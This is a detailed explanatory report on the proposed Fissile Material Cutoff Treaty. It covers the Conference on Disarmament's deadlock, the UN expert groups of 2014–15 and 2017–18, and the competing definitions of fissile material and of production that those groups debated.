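# UN Expert Groups on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty, 2014–2018, and Whether They Brought It Closer

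## What is the cutoff treaty, and why has the Conference on Disarmament never negotiated it?

A fissile material cutoff treaty, or FMCT, would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed to negotiate it but has held only two committee meetings on it, both in 1998. With the Conference deadlocked, the General Assembly convened two groups of government experts, in 2014–15 and 2017–18, to study what the treaty might contain.

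### Fissile material

Fissile material is, roughly, material that can sustain a nuclear explosion. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, though governments disagree about the exact legal definition. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), its nuclei split when slow neutrons strike them, releasing energy and new neutrons that can split more nuclei.

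Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. This is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes behave the same way chemically and differ only slightly in mass. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has 20 per cent or more, and weapons-grade HEU usually has 90 per cent or more. An operator can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make HEU, so closing the military plants would not by itself end a state's ability to produce it.

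Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors make it when neutrons irradiate uranium. A state then has to extract it chemically from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is highly radioactive. The chemistry is still easier than enrichment, because it separates different elements rather than isotopes of the same element. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 93 per cent plutonium-239. Reactor-grade plutonium is roughly 76 per cent plutonium-239, and the Union of Concerned Scientists considers it usable in weapons too.

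### What a production ban would cap

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of these two materials, so a state that stops making them limits the size of its arsenal. Stopping production does not shrink the arsenal, because uranium-235 and plutonium-239 take many thousands of years to decay and weapon-makers can reuse material from old warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reports in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that France has said it will, as necessary, reuse material from the warheads it retired in the 1990s. The panel estimates that at the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which about 1,100 tonnes of HEU and 140 tonnes of plutonium were in weapons or available for them.

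Nine states hold the world's nuclear weapons, and their stocks are wildly unequal. Podvig (2024), in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives these estimates for 2023, in tonnes, of material in weapons or available for them:

| State | HEU | Plutonium | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | Stopped, moratorium announced |
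| United States | 361 | 38.4 | Stopped, moratorium announced |
| France | 25 | 6 | Stopped, moratorium announced |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 | Stopped, moratorium announced |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | Apparently stopped, no moratorium announced |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 | Plutonium and HEU |
| India | none | 0.7 | Plutonium |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | Uncertain |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 | Both programmes appear active |

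India makes HEU, but apparently as fuel for naval reactors. IPFM lists Israel among the states believed to produce plutonium, but Podvig thought in 2024 that Israel's reactor was probably making tritium, a hydrogen isotope that is not fissile.

The first five states in the table are the ones that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's other members have renounced nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material to check that none of it goes into bombs. A ban on future production would therefore impose nothing new on most countries. For the five, it would make what they already do legally binding and subject to inspection. The real change would be in India, Pakistan, North Korea and perhaps Israel. Pakistan's four production reactors at Khushab can add as much as 40 kilograms of plutonium a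 year, or up to 8 per cent, to a stock of about 500 kilograms. A cutoff would end that growth but let Russia keep its existing 88 tonnes.

### How one state can stop the Conference

All nine of these states are members of the Conference. Its July 2022 rules of procedure provide for a membership of the nuclear-weapon states and 60 others, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Conference on Disarmament, 2022). Under Rule 18, the Conference "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus", with no exception for procedural decisions.

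The consensus rule matters because members must make several procedural decisions before they can negotiate the text of a treaty. At the start of each annual session, they adopt an agenda and then a programme of work, which includes a timetable. To negotiate, they normally also need to set up a subsidiary body, define its mandate and choose a chair. Any of the 65 members can block any of these decisions without having to say that it opposes the treaty. The decisions cover only one session, so members start again the following January. The presidency rotates every four working weeks in English alphabetical order, so a 24-week session has six presidents. A majority cannot vote to remove the consensus rule, because amending the rules also requires consensus.

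There is still a case for the consensus rule. Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015), a working paper for the Conference, defended consensus as the way for each member to protect its vital security interests. The rule also has a practical justification that does not depend on Pakistan's position. A majority could write a treaty without Pakistan and India, but it would mostly bind states that do not intend to produce fissile material for weapons.

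### From the 1993 resolution to the 2009 programme of work

In September 1993 US President Bill Clinton proposed an international agreement to end the production of fissile material for weapons. That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 48/75 L, which recommended negotiating a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty" to do this. A handful of states had opposed such texts for years, but this one passed by consensus. According to Johnson (1998), in *FMT*, it won consensus by leaving out stockpiles, whereas earlier resolutions had referred to the "production and stockpiling" of fissile material. Rebecca Johnson ran the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, and was following the Conference closely at the time. Her account of these early years is the fullest.

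In January 1994 the Conference asked Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, to find out how its members wanted to negotiate the treaty. They soon agreed that the Conference was the right place, but they did not agree on a mandate until March 1995. The text Shannon then presented, in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (1995), is still known as the Shannon mandate. The mandate itself repeats the 1993 formula and directs a committee to negotiate a ban on production. Shannon also recorded that some delegations thought it covered only future production, some thought it covered past production as well, and others wanted to discuss how states manage the material they have. All had agreed that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising for consideration" these issues.

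Each side could therefore accept the text without giving anything up. Johnson called it clever drafting that "fudged" the disagreement. It won consensus, but the members then failed to convene the committee. For the next three years, a second dispute held up negotiations as much as the one over stocks. India led a number of non-aligned countries that would not start negotiating on fissile material without parallel talks on a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and the five nuclear-weapon states refused to take that demand seriously.

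The deadlock broke after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and came under heavy American pressure to make concessions. India indicated that it would drop its demand for a disarmament timetable. Pakistan announced on 30 July that it would accept a committee based on Shannon's report. Israel took longer and, after intense consultations with the United States, agreed only to let talks begin, reserving its position on the substance. The Conference set up the committee on 11 August. It needed more than a week to appoint a chair, Mark Moher of Canada, and could agree to appoint him only until that year's session closed on 9 September. Moher held two meetings and some consultations. Meanwhile, delegations were arguing over the committee's name, since "cut-off" implied that existing stocks were excluded from the talks.

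The committee ended with the session. The Conference's substantive work stopped in 1999 because members could not re-establish it or its sister committee on security assurances, according to a UN Geneva press release, *Adoption of the Programme of Work of the Conference on Disarmament* (2009). Security assurances are promises by nuclear-weapon states not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. *Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2013), an overview from the British-American security think tank BASIC, adds that a programme of work also had to settle how to handle other disputes, including one over an arms race in outer space, and that each made consensus harder. The United States was also an obstacle for a time, because the Bush administration held that nobody could negotiate an effectively verifiable treaty.

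Barack Obama reversed that position in 2009, and on 29 May the Conference adopted its first programme of work in more than a decade. The text, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Conference on Disarmament agrees Programme of Work* (2009), set up four working groups. Only the fissile material group was to negotiate, on the basis of the Shannon mandate. The groups on nuclear disarmament, outer space and security assurances were to exchange views or hold discussions.

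The members still needed a second consensus to appoint the chairs and set a calendar. On 10 August Pakistan asked to reopen the draft on these points, according to AFP's *Pakistan holds up start of UN nuclear disarmament talks* (2009). It later tabled amendments. At the end of the month the Conference's president conceded that agreement "still eludes" the members, as quoted in Acheson's *CD unable to implement its programme of work this year* (2009). The session closed in September with no working group in operation. Idriss Jazaïry of Algeria, who had been president when the programme passed, said "Perhaps we were overoptimistic", according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Closes 2009 Substantive Session* (2009). Sixteen years later, *First Ministerial Meeting of the Friends of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2025), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, stated that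 negotiations "have yet to begin".

### The dispute over existing stocks

Pakistan raised procedural objections in 2009, but its underlying objection was to the treaty's scope. Governments have disagreed since before 1995 about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, meaning material produced before it enters into force (UN texts also say "past production"). The five nuclear-weapon states, India and Israel wanted a ban on future production only. Supporters of that version argue, as Podvig sets out, that it would limit the growth of arsenals and extend control to plants outside the NPT, that a treaty covering stocks would be harder to negotiate, and that states can agree on disarmament separately. Egypt, Iran, Algeria and many other non-aligned countries have pressed to include stocks. Critics of the narrow version fear that it would leave countries without nuclear weapons no leverage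 over those that have them. Pakistan's concern is India. Its 2015 paper called a future-only ban "cost-free" for states that already hold far more than they need, and said that it would leave a regional gap in stocks that disadvantages Pakistan. The paper proposed leaving material in warheads alone, reducing the unused military reserve through "mutual and balanced reductions", and putting most other stocks under verification. Pakistan also objects to its treatment in nuclear trade. As IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) reported, the United States and other supplier countries had lifted long-standing restrictions for India but kept them for Pakistan. Pakistan argues that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for bombs.

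The size of the gap depends on which material is counted. Podvig's figures for material available for weapons don't suggest an Indian advantage, since Pakistan has somewhat less plutonium than India but about 5 tonnes of HEU, of which India has none. Pakistan's case rests on most of the roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium that India has separated from power-reactor fuel and keeps outside safeguards. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to use this reactor-grade material directly in weapons, though it is theoretically possible, but notes that India could burn it in a breeder reactor to produce weapons-grade plutonium. He suggests an arrangement to assure Pakistan that this stock stays out of weapons. That seems more promising than further negotiation over the wording of the mandate, although it would not address the trade grievance.

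Pakistan is not the only obstacle, either. India held out before 1998, Israel has never committed itself to the outcome, and BASIC noted that many analysts expected other states' concerns to surface once talks began. Pakistan's open refusal means the others do not have to reveal their positions.

### What a group of governmental experts can do

A group of governmental experts is a temporary panel, typically of diplomats and ministry officials, that studies a subject and reports on it. Under its rules, the Conference can set one up only by consensus, but the General Assembly can do so by majority vote, which made such groups attractive to governments tired of waiting. In 2012 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to appoint a group on the cutoff treaty, drawn from a limited number of states, with fair regional representation.

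The 2014–15 expert group had no power to negotiate a treaty. The title of its report, the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015), continues "that could contribute to but not negotiate" one. A negotiating body has to settle each disputed point or agree to leave it out before it can finish a text for governments to sign, but an expert group can record the disagreement. Like the Conference, the group worked by consensus, yet its members could unanimously adopt a report in which "some experts" wanted the treaty to cover past production and "other experts" did not. They offered their conclusions "without prejudice to national positions", so no government had to stand by what its expert had accepted. The group also could not start negotiations itself. The Assembly had told it to work from the Shannon mandate, and the experts recommended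 negotiating in the Conference, where any one of 65 members could still block the talks.

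## How were the two expert groups set up, and who took part?

Australia and Japan had tried to get specialists discussing the treaty during the Conference's deadlock before the 2014–15 expert group was set up. In 2011 they co-hosted three side events in Geneva, alongside the Conference but outside its agenda, so no member could veto them. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the events ran for nine half-day sessions and were open to delegations from member and observer states, along with experts from their capitals.

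Peter Woolcott, Australia's ambassador, told the Conference that the aim was to build confidence about the treaty and momentum towards negotiating it there (UN Geneva, 2011). The first event, on 14–16 February, covered definitions, with one seminar each on "fissile material", "production" and any other terms a treaty might need. Woolcott did not expect definitive answers, according to *CD discusses other issues*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Conference. He thought the talks had shown how the definitions depend on one another and on the treaty's scope and verification. The next event, on 21–23 March, covered verification.

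Woolcott wrote the chair's report on definitions in a personal capacity, and it committed nobody. Australia's mission sent it to the Conference, where it became document CD/1906. Reaching Critical Will's *The CD debates definitions of fissile materials* noted that the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom and Mexico all spoke in support of the side events. None of them was blocking the Conference at the time. The events provided some continuity with the 2014–15 expert group, because Woolcott and his Japanese co-chair, Akio Suda, both went on to sit in it.

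### Why Canada went to the General Assembly

Canada first asked for a UN expert group in October 2011, in a draft resolution to the First Committee, the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament and decides by majority vote. The draft called for governmental experts to consider options for the treaty, "including the necessary legal and procedural requirements". Other governments objected and the provision was dropped, according to the Arms Control Association's *Frustration Evident in UN First Committee*. The version that passed gave the Conference on Disarmament one more year to agree on a programme of work. If it failed again, the Assembly would consider options for negotiating the treaty. The Assembly adopted this text in December 2011 by 158 votes to 2, with 21 abstentions, the United Nations reported. North Korea and Pakistan voted against.

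After the Conference failed again, Canada renewed its proposal for an expert group. In *The fissile material follies* (2012), Paul Meyer, Canada's former ambassador for disarmament, argued for moving work on the treaty out of Geneva. He wrote that waiting for the Conference year after year resembled "an act of diplomatic madness", and that a government serious about a goal devises a forum that can reach it. For him, that forum was the Assembly, which decides by majority vote.

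But Canada needed more than a majority, because a group without the states that own fissile material would have had little to offer. Meyer reported that Canada wanted a stronger text, with the group meeting as early as 2013, but changed it to bring key states on board. The start moved to 2014, and governments were asked to submit written views in 2013. The resolution also contained what diplomats called a "return clause", under which the group would close and pass on its work if the Conference agreed on and implemented a programme of work that included negotiations on the treaty.

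Canada's ambassador, Guillermo Rishchynski, presented the draft to the First Committee on 5 November 2012. He said that negotiations belonged in the Conference if possible, and that the group was only a way to make progress during the deadlock. United Nations' *Persistent Divisions in First Committee Lock Voting Machine in Familiar Pattern* (2012) summarises the replies. China abstained because the text did not name the Conference as the only viable venue. Egypt, which had asked for an explicit reference to stockpiles, also abstained, partly over the venue. Cuba and Ecuador disliked the group's limited membership. Russia supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph that created the group, which its delegate did not think would help. Pakistan called the proposal "ill-advised". The United Arab Emirates was able to vote yes because the group could only make recommendations.

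Some of the opposition had little to do with fissile material. Meyer attributed most of the Arab League's abstentions to retaliation for Canada's stand against a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East.

The committee approved the draft by 148 votes to 1, with 20 abstentions. On 3 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 67/53 by 166 to 1, with 21 abstentions, and Pakistan again cast the only vote against. The paragraph creating the expert group had less support, passing in a separate vote by 156 to 3, with 27 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. Iran and Syria joined Pakistan in opposing it. Meyer listed India among the abstainers in November, but in December India voted for both the paragraph and the whole resolution.

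### The 2014–15 expert group

Resolution 67/53 set the group's size at 25 states and allowed its experts to make recommendations on "possible aspects" of a treaty "but not negotiate" one. It made the Shannon mandate the basis for their work and set the consensus rule and the "without prejudice" condition.

In January 2013 the UN asked every member state for its views on the treaty, and that October the Secretary-General invited 25 governments to nominate one expert each, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to make recommendations on possible aspects*. The experts also had access to written replies from 17 states outside the group and from the European Union. They met in Geneva for four two-week sessions, two in 2014 and two in 2015. Elissa Golberg, a senior official in Canada's foreign ministry, chaired the group.

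Two specialists from UNIDIR, Mark Finaud and Pavel Podvig, gave the group technical help. The group also asked for briefings from the IAEA and from the bodies responsible for verifying the chemical weapons ban and the nuclear test ban, according to the UN General Assembly document containing its report. The experts adopted that report unanimously on 2 April 2015, according to *The Group of Governmental Experts completed its mandate* by SÚJB, the Czech nuclear regulator. One of SÚJB's officials was a member of the group.

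### The 2017–18 preparatory group

The Assembly spent the next year collecting governments' opinions of the report and then set up a successor group. The First Committee approved the draft resolution in October 2016 by 177 to 1, with 10 abstentions, according to Rauf's chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*. On 23 December the Assembly adopted it as resolution 71/259 by 158 to 2, with 9 abstentions. The number of votes in favour fell mainly because fewer states voted. Pakistan had cast the only vote against the text in committee, but Italy also opposed it in December. Italy's vote is odd because it had sat in the earlier group, and Rauf does not explain it.

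The new mandate went further on paper. The group was to "consider and make recommendations on substantial elements" of a future treaty, again on the basis of the Shannon mandate, and to examine the 2015 report. The mandate no longer included the phrase "but not negotiate". The group also had a grander title, the High-Level FMCT Expert Preparatory Group. But the word "expert" was a late addition to the draft, and a footnote in the UN General Assembly's final text put the group under the rules and established practices for groups of governmental experts. Like the first group, it had 25 states, worked by consensus and had no power to start negotiations. It had half as much time, with one two-week session a year instead of two.

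Another Canadian, Heidi Hulan, chaired this group. It first met from 31 July to 11 August 2017, according to UN Geneva's *High-level fissile material cut-off treaty (FMCT) expert preparatory group concludes its first* (2017). The group unanimously agreed on its report at its last meeting, on 8 June 2018.

### Who was in the room

Eighteen states sat in both groups, and seven seats changed hands.

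| Both groups | 2014–15 only | 2017–18 only |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Ukraine | Algeria, Colombia, Estonia, Morocco, Poland, Senegal, Sweden |

India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty took part in both groups. Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea took part in neither. Pakistan had voted against both resolutions. In 2016 it objected that work under the Shannon mandate did not guarantee that a treaty would address its concerns about existing stocks.

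By Podvig's 2024 estimates, the six nuclear-armed states with experts in the groups held more than 99 per cent of the world's fissile material in weapons or available for them. Of these six, only India still appeared to be producing more for weapons. Pakistan and North Korea also appeared to be doing so, but neither had an expert there to explain what it might accept. The groups were therefore much better placed to discuss existing stocks than to find out what would persuade the remaining producers to stop.

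Although Pakistan was absent, both groups included states that supported covering existing stocks. Egypt sat in both, as did Brazil, which had told the First Committee in 2012 that a treaty would be a concrete step towards disarmament only if it dealt with existing stocks. Algeria, another supporter, joined in 2017. African states held five seats in the second group, up from three in the first, while European states, counting Russia, held eight, down from ten.

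Of the 25 countries in the 2014–15 group, 22 sent diplomats or foreign ministry officials as their experts. The exceptions were the Czech Republic and Kazakhstan, which sent officials from their nuclear regulators, and Finland, which nominated Olli Heinonen, then a fellow at Harvard. Four countries changed their expert between sessions, and Mexico sent three different people. Meyer's *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report* describes most members of the later group as diplomats too.

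The members' backgrounds affect how to read the results. Physicists could have studied how to verify an enrichment plant without caring much who owned it. Diplomats are better placed to know what their governments will tolerate, but they are also under more pressure to defend those limits.

### What the working rules did

Canada could have asked for a more open format. An Assembly majority could start talks on almost anything, but it could not make nuclear-armed states attend. On the day it adopted resolution 67/53, the Assembly also created a working group on nuclear disarmament that any member state could join. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the working group, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly, in Wake of High-Stakes Debate in First Committee* (2012). In December 2016, on the day it set up the preparatory group, the Assembly voted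 113 to 35 to call a conference to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The same four states and Israel had voted against that plan in committee.

Governments risked little by taking part in the two expert groups, because the rules meant that none could be outvoted or held to what its expert had accepted. China abstained on both resolutions and Russia on the second, yet each sent an expert both times. The lack of any binding outcome also gave the experts little reason to make concessions. Meyer made this criticism of the 2017–18 group, writing that its closed-door discussions "offered no incentive to compromise on preferred positions".

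There was a reasonable case for meeting in private. Public meetings tempt diplomats to speak for the record, and Golberg, in a letter to the Secretary-General, described the 2014–15 group as a space for serious discussion in which "no issue was off the table". But governments outside the group had to take its account of the discussion largely on trust, although Golberg's briefings to the Conference and the General Assembly helped a little.

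As a more formal remedy, Resolution 71/259 asked the chair to hold two "open-ended" informal meetings in New York, of two days each, which any UN member could attend. The 2017 meeting was to consider the 2015 report, and at the 2018 meeting the chair was to report on the new group's work. The meetings partly answered Cuba's and Ecuador's complaint about exclusive membership, and they gave Pakistan a way to respond without joining the group. However, they provided only four days of consultation, compared with four weeks of closed sessions, and the group's 25 members still did the drafting.

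When a report needs everyone's approval, as the consensus rule required, contentious points tend to be left out. The 2014–15 group avoided this by attributing views to "most", "many", "some" or "few" experts, without naming their countries. In a footnote to its report, the group explained that it did so because of its unusual size and long meeting time, and because it wanted to convey the detail of the discussion. It added that the method should not set a precedent.

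The method recorded disagreements that a conventional consensus text would probably have lost. But it hid which countries held each view, and that matters more than how many did, because the ban's value depends on a handful of countries. "Some experts" might mean Egypt and Brazil, or it might mean Russia and the United States, and a treaty could survive the objections of the first pair far more easily than those of the second.

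### The risks foreseen in Ottawa

On 8 March 2013, before the Secretary-General had chosen the first group's members, officials and outside experts met in Ottawa to discuss how the group might work. The security think tank BASIC organised the roundtable with Carleton University and Harvard's Belfer Center, and Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for it. Lindborg (2013) summarised the discussion in *Unjamming the FM(C)T* without attributing views to individuals.

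One worry was that states with no interest in a treaty would treat the group as a "box ticking" exercise. The evidence for 2014–15 is mixed. Russia had doubted that the group would be useful but still sent the director of its non-proliferation and arms control department. India sent a senior official and named its Geneva ambassador as an alternate. This suggests that the two governments took the meetings seriously, but not that they were willing to change their positions. SÚJB called the result "the most thorough and in-depth examination" of many of the questions since the idea of the treaty arose, and Golberg also praised it, but both had taken part. The criticism applies more to the 2017–18 group. Meyer judged that it produced a similar "menu" of options without narrowing the range, despite an explicit intention to build on the earlier report.

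Participants also feared that the group would spend its 2015 sessions haggling over the wording of its report. They suggested interim reports with earlier deadlines to keep up momentum and let outsiders follow the work. The final report mentions the chair's briefings but no interim reports, and the experts adopted the text only at the end of their last session. So drafting may well have taken up much of 2015, particularly if the experts had to agree on whether to attribute each opinion to "some" or "many" of them, though this is hard to tell from outside because the sessions were closed.

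According to the roundtable, similar groups had tended towards a "lowest common denominator", and close supervision by governments could make this worse because officials would come mainly to restate national interests. Governments certainly did supervise the experts closely, given how many members worked for foreign ministries. Even so, the report was not bland, at least in 2015, because the experts recorded their differences instead of cutting them. They could not resolve those differences, and the roundtable had been right that a consensus rule would bring some of the Conference's difficulties into the group.

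Another concern was that much of the world saw the treaty as a Western project. The roundtable raised the idea of having two chairs, one from the Western group and one from the developing countries. Instead, Canada, which had led the campaign for an expert group, chaired both expert groups alone.

The more hopeful participants thought that the group's existence might act as an informal deadline and prompt the Conference to act. The return clause provided for that case but was never used, because the Conference did not agree to negotiate while either group was sitting. Others in Ottawa had expected this, and thought that the treaty's supporters would eventually have to find a new forum for the negotiations themselves.

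## Which material would the treaty cover, according to the 2014–15 group?

The 2014–15 expert group agreed that the treaty's central rule would be a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, applied equally to every member. According to the group's report, published by the UN General Assembly, the treaty would not restrict civilian production. It would also allow production for non-explosive ("non-proscribed") military uses, chiefly fuel for naval reactors.

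A state could therefore keep making the same material in the same plants, provided it could show that none of it went into weapons. The treaty's effect would depend on which substances counted as fissile material and whether it covered material made before it entered into force. The experts settled neither question. They agreed that a treaty had to define "fissile material", "fissile material production" and "fissile material production facilities", and that HEU and separated plutonium should be central to any definition. They examined four definitions of fissile material, without choosing one or ruling out others.

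### Four definitions of fissile material

Podvig (2016), in *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*, which he first drafted as input to the group, explains that uranium with less than about 6 per cent uranium-235 cannot explode, because the uranium-238 in it captures too many neutrons. Above that level, uranium becomes gradually easier to use in a weapon as enrichment rises. Inside a neutron reflector, a sphere of uranium needs a mass of about 400 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction at 20 per cent enrichment, about 120 kilograms at 40 per cent and about 70 kilograms at 60 per cent. Since no single point on this scale marks where uranium becomes weapon material, a legal threshold has to rest on a judgement about what is practical.

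The broadest definition was "special fissionable material", from Article XX of the IAEA's statute. It covers plutonium-239, uranium-233 (a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium), uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233, and any mixture containing these. Enriched means above the natural level, so ordinary power-reactor fuel counts. The plutonium in spent fuel counts too. Supporters said that states already knew the definition from their safeguards agreements, and that it would give the fullest picture of each state's nuclear activities. Opponents replied that inspectors would spend a lot of money checking material that nobody could put directly into a weapon. Supporters answered that inspectors need not check all of it equally closely.

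Other experts preferred "unirradiated direct-use material", also an IAEA term. Direct-use material is material that a state can make into a weapon without enriching it further or transmuting it in a reactor. The group gave the thresholds as uranium with 20 per cent or more uranium-235, uranium-233 or both, and plutonium with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off too much heat for practical use in weapons. The word "unirradiated" excludes spent fuel, whose radioactivity makes the plutonium hard to get at. But Podvig notes that after about a century in storage, this radioactivity falls to the level at which the IAEA's security guidance treats material as unirradiated.

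The 20 per cent line is somewhat arbitrary. It dates from the 1950s, when the United States was supplying research reactors abroad and judged that this level reasonably balanced usefulness in a reactor against usefulness in a weapon. Supporters still thought the definition best matched the materials suited to weapons, though some conceded that material outside it might need limited checks. Some critics thought it covered too much of the civilian fuel cycle, while others thought it covered too little.

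A few experts wanted to cover only weapons-grade material (uranium with 90 per cent or more uranium-235 or uranium-233, and plutonium with more than 95 per cent plutonium-239). They argued that no state with a modern arsenal would use lower-grade material, and that a narrow treaty would be cheap to verify. In the report's wording, they also argued that the IAEA already verifies that states outside the NPT are not diverting nuclear material. That is wrong as written. Almost all the fissile material in the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT is unsafeguarded, according to Podvig, so the experts presumably meant NPT members without nuclear weapons.

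Many experts objected that a state could evade a weapons-grade ban by producing material of a slightly lower grade. There is historical support for this objection, since the Hiroshima bomb contained uranium enriched to 80 per cent and the United States has successfully tested a device made with lower-grade plutonium. The definition put to the group set thresholds of 90 per cent for uranium and 95 per cent for plutonium, the same figures that Russia's statements on the treaty imply. Podvig sees no special significance for weapon design in these figures, which partly reflect what was efficient to produce. Governments also differ on the threshold for plutonium. The United States apparently counts it as weapon-grade above 93 per cent plutonium-239, and the United Kingdom at about 92 per cent.

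The last option was to let negotiators set an isotopic composition, weighing political and legal factors as well as technical ones. The report credits this idea to "a few", but Golberg, the group's chair, attributed a version of it to a single expert when she presented the report to the First Committee in October 2015, according to the United Nations record. Supporters expected the threshold to be close to the composition used in weapons and so avoid complicating legitimate uses of HEU and plutonium. Many others called the idea imprecise and feared that it would miss usable material and undermine the IAEA's established term.

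This last option in effect postponed the decision. Proposals for a middle threshold usually put it at 40 to 60 per cent uranium-235 and 60 to 80 per cent plutonium-239. India reportedly enriches its submarine fuel to between 30 and 45 per cent, so a 50 per cent threshold would leave that fuel outside the treaty, but a 40 per cent threshold might cover it. Podvig judged the middle option largely redundant, because it might differ too little from a weapons-grade ban to justify the complication.

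### Four materials put through the definitions

The table applies the first three definitions to newly produced material, with the plutonium already separated from spent fuel at a reprocessing plant. It leaves out the fourth definition, which contains no numbers.

| Material | Article XX | Unirradiated direct use | Weapons-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 4% uranium-235 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
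| Uranium, 60% uranium-235 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Plutonium, 94% plutonium-239 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Leaving out uranium enriched to 4 per cent, the usual fuel for power reactors, matters less than it might seem, because it cannot explode and inspectors would still have reason to visit the plant that made it, which could also produce HEU. But a state might feed it into a secret enrichment plant, which would then need to do much less enrichment than if it started from natural uranium.

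The same risk is greater at 60 per cent, because so much of the enrichment is already done. Under a treaty that covered only weapons-grade material, a state could legally stockpile this uranium and finish enriching it later. It might not even need to enrich it further, because most HEU in modern designs is in the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon, where Podvig thinks the enrichment level may matter less. Some American weapons apparently used intermediate enrichments.

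The worst gap is that a treaty with a 95 per cent threshold would not cover plutonium with 94 per cent plutonium-239, which is weapon-grade by the American and British standards. The proportion of plutonium-239 falls the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, so a government could keep producing plutonium for bombs by leaving its fuel in slightly longer. Some versions of the proposal lower the threshold to 90 per cent, which would cover this plutonium but leave the same problem just below the new threshold.

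Reactor-grade plutonium is further from any of these thresholds. Podvig puts its plutonium-239 content at about 60 per cent for common power reactors, though the share varies with the reactor and how long the fuel was in it. Some governments have argued that this plutonium is unsuitable for weapons, but the US Department of Energy concluded in a 1997 study that even a first-generation design could use it to produce a reliable explosion of one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced nuclear-weapon state could build weapons with it comparable to those made with weapons-grade plutonium. By Podvig's 2024 estimates, about 420 tonnes of the world's separated plutonium came from non-military programmes or carry a commitment against military use, three times as much as is available for weapons.

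Of the three, the direct-use definition seems the best compromise. It covers everything in the table that a state could put straight into a weapon, without requiring inspectors to follow every load of power-reactor fuel. The case for the weapons-grade definition is mainly political, and it was still being made ten years after the group reported. In *A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, Podvig (2025) outlined a treaty limited to weapons-grade plutonium and HEU, an idea he presented in Washington that August. It would exempt most civilian material and most production for naval use. He argued that it would be much simpler to verify and would take account of the positions of some key nuclear states. A narrower treaty could well be more useful than a broad one if those states would join only the narrower one, but not if its threshold let them keep producing plutonium at 94 per cent.

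### What counts as producing it

Many experts wanted to define production as only enrichment and reprocessing, the steps that yield material usable in weapons. Others wanted the definition to also cover plants earlier in the fuel cycle, though not uranium mines and mills.

Supporters of a broader definition were partly concerned with fairness. Some experts thought that the treaty should help correct what they saw as the unequal burden of safeguards on the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states. If the treaty covered only enrichment and reprocessing, the nuclear-armed states would face lighter obligations. Defenders of the narrow definition said that covering more plants would cost a lot and add little evidence that states were complying. Their opponents replied that inspectors need not visit every plant equally often.

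Podvig (2016), in a companion paper also titled *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*, points out that the choice is linked to the definition of fissile material. If plutonium inside spent fuel counts as fissile material, irradiating uranium in a reactor is production, and every power reactor becomes a production facility. If only separated plutonium counts, production happens at the reprocessing plant. Podvig suggests that the treaty could define production as any activity that creates new fissile material, instead of listing technologies. That would also cover unusual methods, such as enriching plutonium, but it would make the definition of fissile material even more important.

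The experts also disagreed about small facilities. Some wanted to separate laboratories from industrial plants so inspectors would not waste time on tiny quantities. Others feared that a state could accumulate a useful amount by producing a little at each of several exempt sites. The group left negotiators to weigh a minimum capacity against that risk. It also left open whether the definition should distinguish working plants from closed or dismantled ones.

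### Neptunium, americium and tritium

Reactors also produce neptunium and americium, two elements that could in theory fuel a nuclear explosion. Neither appears in the IAEA definitions the group considered. The experts recognised that no current weapon uses them, but some worried that leaving them out of the treaty would give weapon designers a reason to turn to them.

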